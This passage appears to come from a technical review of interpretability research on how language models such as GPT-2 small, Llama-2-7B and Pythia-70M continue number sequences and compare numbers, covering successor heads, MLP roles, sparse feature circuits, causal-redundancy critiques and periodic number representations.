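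Their objection applies most strongly to the MLPs in the GPT-2 circuits and to head 0.1, which is also in the IOI circuit. Heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 are not in the IOI circuit, so GPT-2 small doesn't need them for every task. To learn more, a researcher would have to remove these three heads and measure the effect on performance in tasks that involve no sequence.

### What MLP 9 does

Removing MLP 9 from the intact model lowers performance by 71% on numerals and by 84% on both number words and months. Only MLP 0 has comparable effects. Lan and colleagues think MLP 9 is mainly responsible for producing the next item, and that head 9.1 may only boost the result or act as a backup.

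Their main evidence comes from the logit lens. The top prediction is normally the latest item after MLP 8 and the next item after MLP 9. This change occurs on 99.7% of the numeral prompts, 97.3% of the month prompts and 90.9% of the number-word prompts. For example, given only "8 9 10 11", the top token changes from " 11" to " 12".

The change could come partly or wholly from the attention heads of layer 9, including head 9.1, because in GPT-2 they also add their outputs between those two readings. For numerals, the MLP is more likely to be the main cause, since ablating head 9.1 causes only a 9% drop. For months, the head's share could be much larger.

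*Mechanistically Interpreting Time in GPT-2 Small* gives a different account of MLP 9. The paper studies next-day prediction and compares the model's prediction immediately before and after each MLP, which leaves the heads out of the comparison. MLP 9 raised the score of the correct day more than any other MLP did, and the scores shifted from the current day to the next. The paper describes this as "decopying", in which MLP 9 lowers the score of the current day after copying heads have pushed it too high. On this view, head 9.1 produces the next day, and MLP 9 reduces competition from the current day.

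The logit difference used in the sequence experiments can't settle the matter, because it rises in both cases. Write $o$ for MLP 9's output at the last position on a prompt where the latest item is 5, and $\bar{u}$ for the average output vector of the other numbers. Its direct contribution, leaving aside layer normalisation, splits into two parts:

$$(u_6 - u_5) \cdot o = \underbrace{(u_6 - \bar{u}) \cdot o}_{\text{raises the next item}} + \underbrace{(\bar{u} - u_5) \cdot o}_{\text{lowers the latest item}}$$

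If MLP 9 produces the successor, the first term should be large. If it only suppresses the current item, the first term should be close to zero and the second should be large. Neither study measures the two terms separately.

The next-day results suggest that MLP 9 promotes the next day as well as suppressing the current one. If it only suppressed Monday, the other six days should gain equally, but the visible gain went to Tuesday. This evidence is weak because the researchers rescaled the scores of the seven days before comparing them. If head 9.1 had already raised Tuesday, lowering Monday alone could make Tuesday stand out more.

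On "six seven eight nine", the top prediction after MLP 9 is the numeral "10", and it becomes the word "ten" only after MLP 11. The model seems to determine the next position in the sequence before the form of the answer. This fits the split between position and type that *Successor Heads* describes, but both head 9.1 and MLP 9 could be responsible for the first step.

The results for months are harder to explain by head 9.1 alone. Lan and colleagues found that when the head's OV map receives a month, its top five tokens don't include months. Given " August", it promotes "eighth" and "ninth". But in the next-month version of the *Mechanistically Interpreting Time in GPT-2 Small* task, the same head ranked the right month above the other eleven on all but one prompt. The head apparently distinguishes the next month from the others but promotes other kinds of token more strongly, so a later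 component, plausibly MLP 9, has to favour months.

Haskins and Adams side with the production account and credit MLPs 9 and 10 together. They also trained a linear probe to predict the next numeral from the residual stream, and its accuracy reached 75% in layer 8 and 94% in layer 9. This accuracy is no evidence about where the increment happens, or that the successor is present before MLP 9 runs, because every prompt counts up by one. A probe that detects only the latest numeral, such as 5, will learn to answer 6.

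MLP 9 probably both promotes the next item and suppresses the latest one, in proportions that may vary with the task. The ablations show that GPT-2 small depends heavily on MLP 9 for all three kinds of sequence.

### Similar heads in Llama-2-7B

For Llama-2-7B, Lan and colleagues used bare sequences and a single backward sweep to save computation. The tokenizer splits 10, 11 and 12 into digits, so they restricted numerals to 1 to 9, which leaves five four-number sequences with a one-token answer. Each resulting circuit contains 80 to 100 components, including most of the MLPs. Three heads stand out.

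| Head removed from the circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| 16.0 | 27% | 14% | 14% |
| 20.17 | 57% | 40% | 27% |

Head 5.25 resembles GPT-2 small's head 4.4 and links items only when they are in order. Head 20.17 resembles head 9.1, since it attends from the last position only to the latest item, and its OV map often promotes the successor. Its successor score is 33%, compared with an average of 0.5% across all heads, and only 12 of the model's 1,024 heads ever promote the next item by this test. Head 16.0 looks a little like 7.11, but Lan and colleagues say its role is unclear.

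The two clear matches are more convincing because the researchers found the heads that mattered before examining what they did. If they had instead searched 1,024 attention patterns for one that looks like head 4.4, they would probably have found something. GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B also have different developers, training data and tokenizers, unlike GPT-2 small and Distil-GPT2. The match may not extend to every model, because Xu found that the attention patterns of the top-ranked successor candidates differ between models.

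The tokenizer splits longer numbers into several tokens, so heads 5.25 and 20.17 link individual digits. They usually link the last digit of one number to the last digit of an earlier one, but when the sequence goes up in hundreds, they link the digits that change, such as the "3" in 300 and the "2" in 200.

### Do sequences and arithmetic share a circuit?

Lan and colleagues then removed all the heads in each Llama circuit, about 80 to 90 at a time, and tested the model on other problems. They used zero ablation because it isn't obvious what replacement data to use for an ordinary question. For comparison, they removed 100 random heads and averaged the results over 50 such choices. The figures are the share of 50 prompts that the model no longer completed correctly.

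| Prompts | Numerals heads | Number-word heads | Months heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting in ones | 96% | 100% | 98% | 3% |
| Counting in threes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Two-digit addition | 98% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 96% | 92% | 94% | 20% |
| One-digit addition | 62% | 46% | 92% | 16% |
| One-digit subtraction | 72% | 46% | 74% | 12% |

They conclude that counting, addition and subtraction share circuits. The contrast with random heads is large, and the number of heads removed can't fully explain it, because the random sets contained slightly more heads than the circuits.

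General damage to the model could still explain much of the effect. Heads were included in the circuits because removing them hurts performance, and some of them may help the model process any kind of text. The random sets excluded the 16 heads common to all three circuits and were not matched to the circuits by layer. Zero ablation adds to the problem because it also removes the heads' average outputs. With about 85 heads ablated at once, a wrong answer to "47 + 35" may reveal very little about addition.

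The one-digit results also fit well with general damage to the model. Removing the months heads broke 92% of the one-digit additions, while removing the numerals heads broke 62%. If arithmetic used the same components as counting in numerals, removing the numerals heads should have hurt it most. The months set may contain more heads that the model needs for every task.

Errors are better evidence when they have a recognisable form. When asked to list the months, the model without the months heads repeated some and skipped others, which is a failure of ordering. Without the numerals heads it stopped at June, and without the number-word heads it stopped at February, but stopping early could have many causes. Removing 86 random heads left the order of the months intact in 47 of 50 trials.

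Removing only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 is a cleaner test, since it leaves over 99% of the heads in place. On questions such as which month it will be nine months after August, this made the model answer incorrectly on 16 of 43 prompts (37%), compared with an average of 13% when three random heads were removed. On questions about a date some days ahead, it did so on 24% of 41 prompts, compared with 9%. The wrong dates were often only a few days off, such as September 12th instead of September 14th, which looks more like a calculation error than a general breakdown. However, both samples are small.

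Simple counting was harder to break than these word problems. Lan and colleagues report that the model usually continued sequences like "1 2 3" until about 40 to 80 heads were missing, and suggest that the large circuits contain many backups. The three heads therefore contribute importantly to counting in Llama-2-7B, but the model can usually count without them.

The missing control is a set of unrelated questions of similar difficulty. Elhelo and Geva included one for Pythia-12B and found that removing the next-year heads barely affected other relations. Li and Subramani found that damage to arithmetic can be specific too. Removing components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit eliminated 95% of their models' accuracy on addition and 25% of it on the other tasks. If removing the sequence heads of Llama-2-7B produced a similar gap between arithmetic and, say,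 questions about capital cities, the case for a shared circuit would be much stronger.

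## Numbered lists in Pythia-70M

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) sorted 10,000 of Pythia-70M's correct predictions into groups according to which weights they seemed to depend on. One group consisted of predictions that continued number sequences. The researchers weren't looking for any particular task, whereas studies of counting usually start with that task and write prompts for it.

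### Grouping predictions by their gradients

The search started from a conjecture that a language model's abilities consist of many separate skills, each of which the model has either learned or not. If so, two predictions that use the same skill should depend on the same weights. To test for this, Michaud and colleagues computed a gradient $g$ for each prediction. It lists how much the loss (the negative log-probability of the right token) would change if each weight changed slightly. Two predictions that rely on the same weights should have gradients pointing in similar directions, even if the two texts have no words in common. The similarity of predictions $i$ and $j$ is

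$$\hat{C}_{ij} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left( \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\| \, \|g_j\|} \right)$$

which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0.5 for perpendicular ones.

The predictions came from The Pile, the collection of text used to train Pythia. Michaud and colleagues kept only tokens that the model predicted with a probability above about 90%. They also dropped cases that the model could solve by copying, where the answer had followed the same two tokens earlier in the text. They then sorted the remaining tokens into 400 clusters using spectral clustering, a standard method that groups items by their pairwise similarities.

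In most clusters, the model predicts the same token every time. The incrementing cluster contains many different number tokens, so a shared answer can't explain why the method grouped them. Similar answers might still explain part of the grouping, because the gradients also depend on the output vectors of the correct tokens, and numbers may have similar output vectors.

A cluster is a set of examples to investigate, not an explanation of how the model works. The method assumes that each prediction uses a single skill, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". They also tested the method on a small network trained on 500 known subtasks. Gradients were more similar within a subtask than between subtasks, but the cluster sizes did not reproduce the subtasks' true frequencies.

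### Features instead of heads and neurons

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) extended the search to as many as 100,000 predictions and automatically built a circuit for each of thousands of clusters. Their cluster 382 contains incrementing sequences, including lists with text between the items, such as "Step 1. Download ... Step 2. Double click ... Step 3. After ... Step".

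The nodes of these circuits are sparse autoencoder features. For an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder gives

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total activation, so most features are inactive on any given token. Marks and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for the embedding and for every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Each has 32,768 features. In the layer 3 attention output, about 169 of them are active at a time, and together they account for 89% of the variance.

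The unexplained part stays in the circuit as an "error node", so its information isn't lost, but nobody can interpret the node. An attention feature also describes the combined output of all eight heads in its layer, so a succession feature may come from several heads rather than a single successor head.

Researchers use features because they should be easier to understand than neurons. Volunteers from a machine learning community rated randomly chosen features at 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability and random neurons at 32.6. The difference is clear, but a typical feature is still far from fully interpretable.

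### Estimating each feature's effect

Let $m$ be the negative log-probability of the right next token. The effect of a feature with activation $a$ is the change in $m$ when the feature is set to zero:

$$\text{IE} = m(x;\, a \leftarrow 0) - m(x)$$

A positive value means that the feature helped. Zero is a natural replacement value for a feature that is inactive most of the time, although it is an arbitrary one for a head's output.

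Pythia-70M has nearly 600,000 features, too many to ablate individually on every text. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients with ten points between zero and the feature's real activation:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = -\frac{a}{10} \sum_{k=0}^{9} \left. \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} \right|_{ka/10}$$

Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where a model would first represent which numbers are present.

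For each feature, they summed the estimates over all token positions in a text and averaged the totals over the cluster. They kept a feature in the incrementing circuit if this average was above 0.4 in absolute value, and a connection if its estimated effect was above 0.04. Removing a helpful feature that only just passes would cut the right token's probability by about a third ($e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$), so the circuit contains only features with large effects. Summing over positions hides whether a feature acts on an earlier list item or at the point of prediction.

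Marks and colleagues drew the complete circuit but gave neither a count of its nodes nor a faithfulness score. The closest comparison is their hand-labelled circuit for choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, which used a threshold of 0.1, had 86 nodes and recovered 21% of the model's performance. The incrementing circuit could recover more or less, so it is best read as a sketch of the strongest influences on the prediction.

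### General succession and specific induction

The cluster looks like one skill, but Marks and colleagues found two mechanisms in its circuit.

The first consists of general succession features in the layer 3 attention output. They increment many different numbers and letters, in contexts such as chapter headings, "A, B, C", Roman numerals and a list of integers in code.

The second is induction, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes what came after it, so "A B ... A" is followed by "B". The induction features in this circuit are narrow. One responds when a repeated item was previously followed by "3", as in "Step 3 ... Step", and promotes "3", "III" and "4". Another does the same for "7".

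In the example with "Step", the last token is a word, so the model must retrieve a number from earlier in the text before it can increment it. Induction retrieves the 3, and succession turns it into a 4. The two mechanisms feed features in layer 5 that are specific to a single increment. The most active one in the residual stream promotes "4" after "3" in lists where the same string precedes every item.

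This also explains how induction could matter in a cluster even though the researchers had filtered out copying. Their filter dropped a prediction if the last token and the answer had already appeared next to each other. "Step 4" has not appeared yet, so the example passes, even though the model uses a form of copying on the way to the answer.

However, by the time the model reaches the fourth "Step", the earlier ones have been followed by 1, 2 and 3, and induction could retrieve any of those numbers. Something must favour the latest or largest, and the descriptions of the features don't identify it.

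### How the succession feature arises

In the original circuit, the general succession feature appears in layer 3 with no incoming connections. Mueller (2024), who also worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for what activates it in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Mueller kept the method, the cluster and both thresholds, but the new circuit explains the activation of this feature, number 14579 in the layer 3 attention output, rather than the log-probability of the correct token.

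The new circuit contains two chains that lead towards this feature:

| Layer | Numbers | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | particular numbers | all commas |
| 1 | sequences of numbers, in any order | commas within lists of numbers |
| 2 | increasing sequences of numbers | commas and items in comma-separated number lists |

These features feed narrow induction features, which support the succession feature. The number chain suggests that a model could detect a sequence in two steps, first detecting that there are several numbers and then that they are increasing. Heads 1.5 and 4.4 in GPT-2 small may divide the work similarly.

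Mueller assigned the labels by hand, from the texts that activate each feature and the tokens whose scores change most when the feature is ablated. The distinction between "in any order" and "increasing" would be more convincing after a test on pairs of lists with the same numbers, one in order and one shuffled. If the labels are right, the layer 1 features should respond equally to both lists and the layer 2 features only to the ordered one. Mueller reports no such test and calls the case an anecdote.

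Some of the circuit's features are also specific to the cluster because they respond to citations with a number in square brackets, which are common there. These features help explain the cluster's texts but probably reveal little about counting in general. Mueller also found that feature 14579 responds mainly to numbers, so "general succession" may be too broad a name for it.

### Effects that do not carry along a chain

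The first circuit may have left out the detectors of increasing sequences because ablation tests rely on a counterfactual definition of causation. Under this definition, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller argues that this definition creates two problems when applied to neural networks.

Dependence is not always transitive. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking. But the survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have been safe without it.

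The same thing can happen in the succession circuit. In these invented numbers, the right token's probability stops rising once the succession feature is moderately active:

| Feature removed | Activation of the succession feature | Probability of "4" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Increasing-sequence detector | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Succession feature | 0 | 0.20 |

The detector affects the succession feature, which affects the answer, but removing the detector doesn't change the answer. A search that measures only effects on the answer will therefore discard the detector.

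If one component affects a second and the second affects a third, certain mathematical conditions can guarantee that the first affects the third. For example, it is enough that every path from the first to the third passes through the second, and that the first can set the second to any value. Mueller thinks individual heads, neurons and features will rarely meet such conditions, because many parallel paths run through each layer. The whole residual stream is a bottleneck that every path passes through, but it is too large a unit to explain much.

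As a remedy, Mueller proposes treating each connection as a claim about two neighbouring components only, and keeping at least some features that influence other features without visibly changing the answer. This makes the circuit much larger, since almost any feature influences something. To limit its size, he recommends using more varied texts, so that features tied to one format, such as the citation features, fall below the threshold. He also recommends checking the circuit on test data that differ in controlled ways from the texts used to find it.

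### Causes that hide each other

The second problem is redundancy. For example, when two heads can back each other up, removing one at a time makes both look useless. Philosophers use the term overdetermination for cases where both causes act at once.

Feature 14579 would have the same problem if the number chain and the punctuation chain could each activate it fully, because removing either one would then change nothing. A more accurate gradient estimate would not help, since the exact effect of removing one chain would also be zero. In fact, features from both chains passed the threshold, so each must have added something that the other did not replace. But if a third route exactly duplicated what these two do together, all three could be missing from the circuit.

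Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which a backup contributes only after the main component fails. He expects preemption to be easier to detect, because researchers can ablate the components they already know and see which others become important. But they must find the main component first, which can be hard, as the backup heads for indirect object identification show.

For redundant causes, Mueller recommends testing in both directions: ablating a feature where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes a minimal example that shows why this can work. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two nodes $A$ and $B$ copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

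$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

A circuit with only $A$ reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only $B$. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. If we set $X = 0$ and force $B$ to 1, the real system outputs 1 but the circuit with only $A$ still outputs 0, which shows that it is missing $B$.

Testing only by ablation or only by restoration isn't enough in general. Chen and colleagues prove that restoring components in a corrupted run can recover all the alternatives in an OR gate but not all the parts of an AND gate, while ablation does the reverse. The incrementing circuit may well contain both kinds of gate. In the "Step" example, retrieving the 3 and incrementing it are both necessary, while the two chains into the succession feature may be partial alternatives. It would be useful to inject feature 14579 into a text with a lone "3" and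 check whether "4" becomes more likely, an experiment Mueller does not report.

The other remedy is to ablate features in combination, for which Mueller suggests greedy searches and practice on toy models with redundancy built in.

### Objections and replies

Mueller argues against accepting a few missed causes in exchange for a faster search, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the omissions could be systematic. For example, if Pythia-70M detects ordered lists in several ways but increments numbers in only one, single ablations would make detection look unimportant compared with incrementing.

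Another objection is that neural networks are continuous, so a redundant feature usually has a small effect rather than none. Mueller grants that this makes partial causes easier to find, but points out that researchers then apply a threshold, which again sorts features into those that count and those that don't. The incrementing circuit, for example, excludes a feature with an effect of 0.39 just as it would a feature with no effect.

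Mueller himself raises the strongest reason for doubt. When he wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although preemption was already well documented. When several components promote the same answer, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect.

*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, replies that every science that learns about causes by intervening has trouble with overlapping causes. It concludes that they are no objection in principle to explaining models by intervening on them. Mueller would probably agree, since he recommends better counterfactual tests rather than a different theory of causation. In practice, it is still not known which features the search for the Pythia circuit missed.

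### Confidence in the features since 2024

The case for sparse features in general has become somewhat stronger. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the verb-agreement experiment on Google's much larger Gemma-2-2B in the conference version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*. A sparse-feature circuit of about 500 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 50,000 to account for half. This comparison overstates the advantage of features, because their circuits also contain error nodes, each of which is a whole vector.

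The new version also added a control to test whether the feature labels are meaningful. Marks and colleagues had trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using data in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They then ablated 55 features that they judged irrelevant to profession, many of them related to gender. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing. This is good evidence that people can use the labels to pick out features with the expected effect, although none of these features concerned counting.

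The evidence for the incrementing circuit itself has hardly changed. The clustering experiments used only Pythia-70M, and Marks and colleagues still describe evaluating the clusters and their circuits as an open problem. They acknowledge that different people might label the same feature differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' 2026 method for handling backups directly addresses one of the problems Mueller raised, but they tested it on attention heads, not features.

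Other recent work questions whether features are needed and whether a feature circuit is the only correct one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) discusses an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, which argues that many individual MLP neurons are already interpretable. Teplica's last-digit neurons in Distil-GPT2 fit that view better than the claim in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that neurons are rarely interpretable. The 2026 paper also reviews experiments on small networks in which several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a result in large models in which one very sparse circuit had no indispensable connection. The feature circuit may therefore describe how Pythia-70M continues "Step 3", but a different set of components could explain the same predictions equally well.

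## How MLP neurons represent and compare numbers

The best-studied number neurons in GPT-2 small compare two numbers instead of incrementing one. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tested the model on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 makes sense. The model spreads most of its probability over roughly the next 15 to 20 years, so a mechanism that only adds one to 32 would not explain its predictions.

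### The greater-than circuit

Write YY for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of the two-digit answer $y$. The main metric is the probability difference:

$$\sum_{y > \text{YY}} p_y \; - \sum_{y \le \text{YY}} p_y$$

The first measure runs from −1 to 1. A model that always predicted "99" would score well on it without using the start year, so Hanna and colleagues also measured how sharply the probability rises at the cutoff, $p_{\text{YY}+1} - p_{\text{YY}-1}$. Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on the first measure and 6.0% on the second. They used only years that the tokenizer splits into two two-digit tokens, as it splits 1732 into "17" and "32", which excluded common years like 1700.

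The replacement prompts change the last two digits of the start year to "01". A component that receives this input should favour every year above 01, including many that are too early for the real prompt. The replacement prompts still require a later year, so this test can find components that carry or compare the year, but not ones that detect that a comparison is needed.

Path patching backwards from the output showed that MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 contribute most directly to the answer. MLP 9 relies on head 9.1 for the start year, and MLP 8 relies on six heads in layers 5 to 8, including 5.5 and 6.9. When only this circuit received the real start year, the probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When the circuit received "01" and the rest of the model received the real start year, the difference was −36.6%, so the model favoured years that were too early.

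The logit lens suggests that the carrying heads raise the score of YY itself, and that MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the scores of the years above it. YY is a wrong answer, but raising its score gives the later layers the year to compare with. MLP 11 seems to raise mostly the first 50 or so years above YY, perhaps because few wars last longer. MLP 8 works mainly through the later MLPs. Patching its indirect contributions lowered performance by 39%, compared with 14% for its direct ones.

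### How neurons add up to a comparison

A single neuron can't compare two years. Its activation $a_i$ depends on the start year, but it always writes the same vector $w_i$. With $u_y$ for the output vector of year $y$, an MLP layer's direct contribution to that year's score, apart from constants and layer normalisation, is

$$\sum_i a_i(\text{YY}) \, (w_i \cdot u_y)$$

Changing the start year makes a single neuron's effect on the year scores stronger or weaker but can't move its cutoff. Several neurons together can move the cutoff because they differ in which start years activate them. In an invented example, neuron P adds 1 to the score of every year above 20, Q to every year above 40, and R to every year above 60.

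| Start year | Active neurons | Score of 10 | Score of 30 | Score of 50 | Score of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | P, Q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 | P, Q, R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The years after the start year always get the highest scores. If each neuron added 3 to a logit instead of 1, a year scoring one step below the top would get about a twentieth of the probability of a valid year.

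Hanna and colleagues patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 and found that most had almost no effect. One important neuron always boosts later years, and another suppresses every year when the start year falls in roughly the last decade of the century. The top ten neurons together produce a rough comparison, and the top 100 or 200 produce a visible step between the start year YY and the next year.

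This could be arithmetic or a lookup table spread across neurons. The circuit transfers well to some other prompts, recovering 98.8% of performance on "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on price ranges. On an increasing list of years, it recovered only 67.8%, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

But the model also uses the circuit when the answer should be an earlier year. Given an event that "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", it still predicts a year later than 17YY. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability, which seems fair.

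A model can favour larger numbers without having detected an increasing sequence. After a short list of random years from the same century, for example, GPT-2 small mostly predicts a number above the last one, using the greater-than circuit. This preference fades as the list grows, and by 20 numbers about half the predictions are lower than the last number.

### What to call head 9.1

Head 9.1 increments days, helps to continue sequences and supports the greater-than task. Its name depends on which task a researcher studied first. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call it GPT-2's "comparison head", although Hanna and colleagues found that the MLPs do the comparing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also list it as absent from Distil-GPT2, which has no layer 9, but head 4.1 is probably its counterpart there. Distil-GPT2 retains 87.7% of the circuit's performance.

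"Successor head" is a better name but still incomplete, because the MLPs may turn the head's output into either a single next item or a range of larger numbers. Naming a head after one task doesn't show that it does nothing else, or that two tasks that use it rely on the same algorithm.

One remedy is to look for a component's other uses before naming it. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track the distance to a target length when the model writes a sentence of a fixed number of words. They then probed unlabelled text for the heads' output and found the same mechanism in other settings, such as formatting text tables.

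### The circuit under newer tools

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked inside the heads. A head's attention weights come from a matrix $W_{QK}$ that scores pairs of positions. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate directions, so that, apart from scaling, the score is a sum:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK} \, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k \, (x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

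A trained mask on each direction keeps as few directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. In head 9.1, direction 31 gave its highest score to the YY token on every prompt, and direction 3 did so on 99.8%. Head 6.9 has one dominant direction of this kind, while head 5.5 has several strong ones. The heads thus have partly redundant ways of finding the year.

Direction 26 of head 9.1 picked out YY on 90.9% of prompts, yet the trained mask removed it almost completely, so attending to the right token doesn't make a direction important. The masks for the whole model removed about 95% of directions, but the pruned model's predictions exactly matched the original's on only 33% of greater-than prompts, compared with 77% for indirect object identification. The lower figure may be partly due to the many valid end years. Ahmad and colleagues report no accuracy for the task, so it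 is unclear how well the pruned model still compares years. Their analysis of these three heads also covers only where the heads attend, not what they write.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examined the MLPs instead, using a cross-layer transcoder. This auxiliary network replaces the MLPs with sparse features, each of which reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Goodfire trained 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and selected those with the most influence on a single prompt whose start year was 1711.

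Some features favour large numbers almost regardless of the start year. Others are very narrow. One affects the prediction only for start years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. These narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than Hanna and colleagues' neurons do. But the features were selected on a prompt about 1711, which favours ones specific to 11, and training for sparsity may itself split a broad computation into narrow pieces. Goodfire acknowledges that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

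The features most relevant to counting have little to do with comparing numbers. One promotes even years after odd ones, another promotes multiples of 5, and a third responds mainly to some start years ending in 1 and promotes years ending in 2. The third feature is also active before a "2" in numbered lists. These patterns repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, as do those of many important neurons in Distil-GPT2.

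### Writing a number as angles

A periodic code represents a number $n$ as a point on a circle, or on several circles with different periods. For period $T$, the point is

$$c_T(n) = \left( \cos \frac{2\pi n}{T}, \; \sin \frac{2\pi n}{T} \right)$$

On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°, so only the last digit affects the position. With period 100, each step is 3.6°, and the numbers from 0 to 99 all have different positions.

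| Number | Angle, period 10 | Point | Angle, period 100 | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 133.2° | (−0.68, 0.73) |
| 38 | 288° | (0.31, −0.95) | 136.8° | (−0.73, 0.68) |

An exact reading of the period-100 circle would be enough to identify 37, but the points for 37 and 38 are so close together that a slightly noisy reading might only show that the number is between 33 and 41. The period-10 circle separates neighbouring numbers clearly and gives the last digit as 7, and 37 is the only number in that range that ends in 7.

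Adding one rotates both points, by 36° on the small circle and 3.6° on the large one. The same matrix works for every number:

$$c_T(n+1) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\frac{2\pi}{T} & -\sin\frac{2\pi}{T} \\ \sin\frac{2\pi}{T} & \cos\frac{2\pi}{T} \end{pmatrix} c_T(n)$$

Carrying takes no extra step. From 39 to 40, the angle on the small circle goes from 324° to 360°, which is the position for 0, and the angle on the large circle increases by 3.6° as usual.

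Rotations and attention heads' OV maps are both linear, so one head could in principle increment every number represented in this code. Successor heads use modulo-10 features, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't show that the heads' OV maps are rotations.

Adding two numbers from the prompt is harder, because the angle of rotation now depends on one of them. The formula $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$ requires multiplying values from the two numbers, which no fixed linear map can do. MLPs are nonlinear, so they have a natural role in addition.

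### From toy networks to language models

Researchers first found circular codes for numbers in small transformers trained only on modular addition, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that these networks generalised to new sums when they learned circular representations. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described how such a network adds by combining angles, a method that became known as the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues then found networks that used a different method, the Pizza algorithm, so models with circular codes can compute with them in different ways.

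Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a similar code in the general language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted the vector for each number from 0 to 99 with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 plus a straight line that tracks the number's size. A circle combined with a line makes a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this helical code for numbers, researchers ran it on a sum with a wrong first number and patched in the vector that the fitted helix gives for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial fit of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix's success isn't just due to the flexibility of its formula.

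In GPT-J, attention heads carry the two numbers to the last position, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and later MLPs turn it into the answer. The model still solved 80% of prompts when all but 1% of its neurons were mean-ablated. Replacing the remaining neurons' inputs with fitted waves kept roughly 75% of the performance with their real inputs. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step of the Clock algorithm, which combines the two numbers' helices.

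Other evidence suggests that periodic codes are common. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) used wave-based probes to decode numbers in ordinary sentences, in six models from three families. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that MLPs used slow waves to approximate the size of a sum, while attention layers used fast waves for its value modulo a small number. They mainly studied a version of GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on addition.

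### A visible wave may not be a usable code

Periodic patterns can also come simply from how often each number occurs in text. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, including GPT-2. The same peaks appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs.

They therefore tested how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The probe scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings. It scored around zero on those of an LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text, even though the LSTM had a stronger period-10 wave.

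The explanation is simple. Group the $N$ numbers by last digit, with $\mu_r$ for the average embedding of the numbers ending in $r$ and $\mu$ for the overall average. The total strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers is

$$\Phi_{10} = \frac{N}{10} \sum_{r=0}^{9} \|\mu_r - \mu\|^2$$

A Fourier peak measures only how far apart the average embeddings of the last-digit groups are. If the embeddings within each group vary even more in the same directions, the groups overlap and a linear probe can't separate them. The peak is necessary for a linear last-digit code but doesn't guarantee one.

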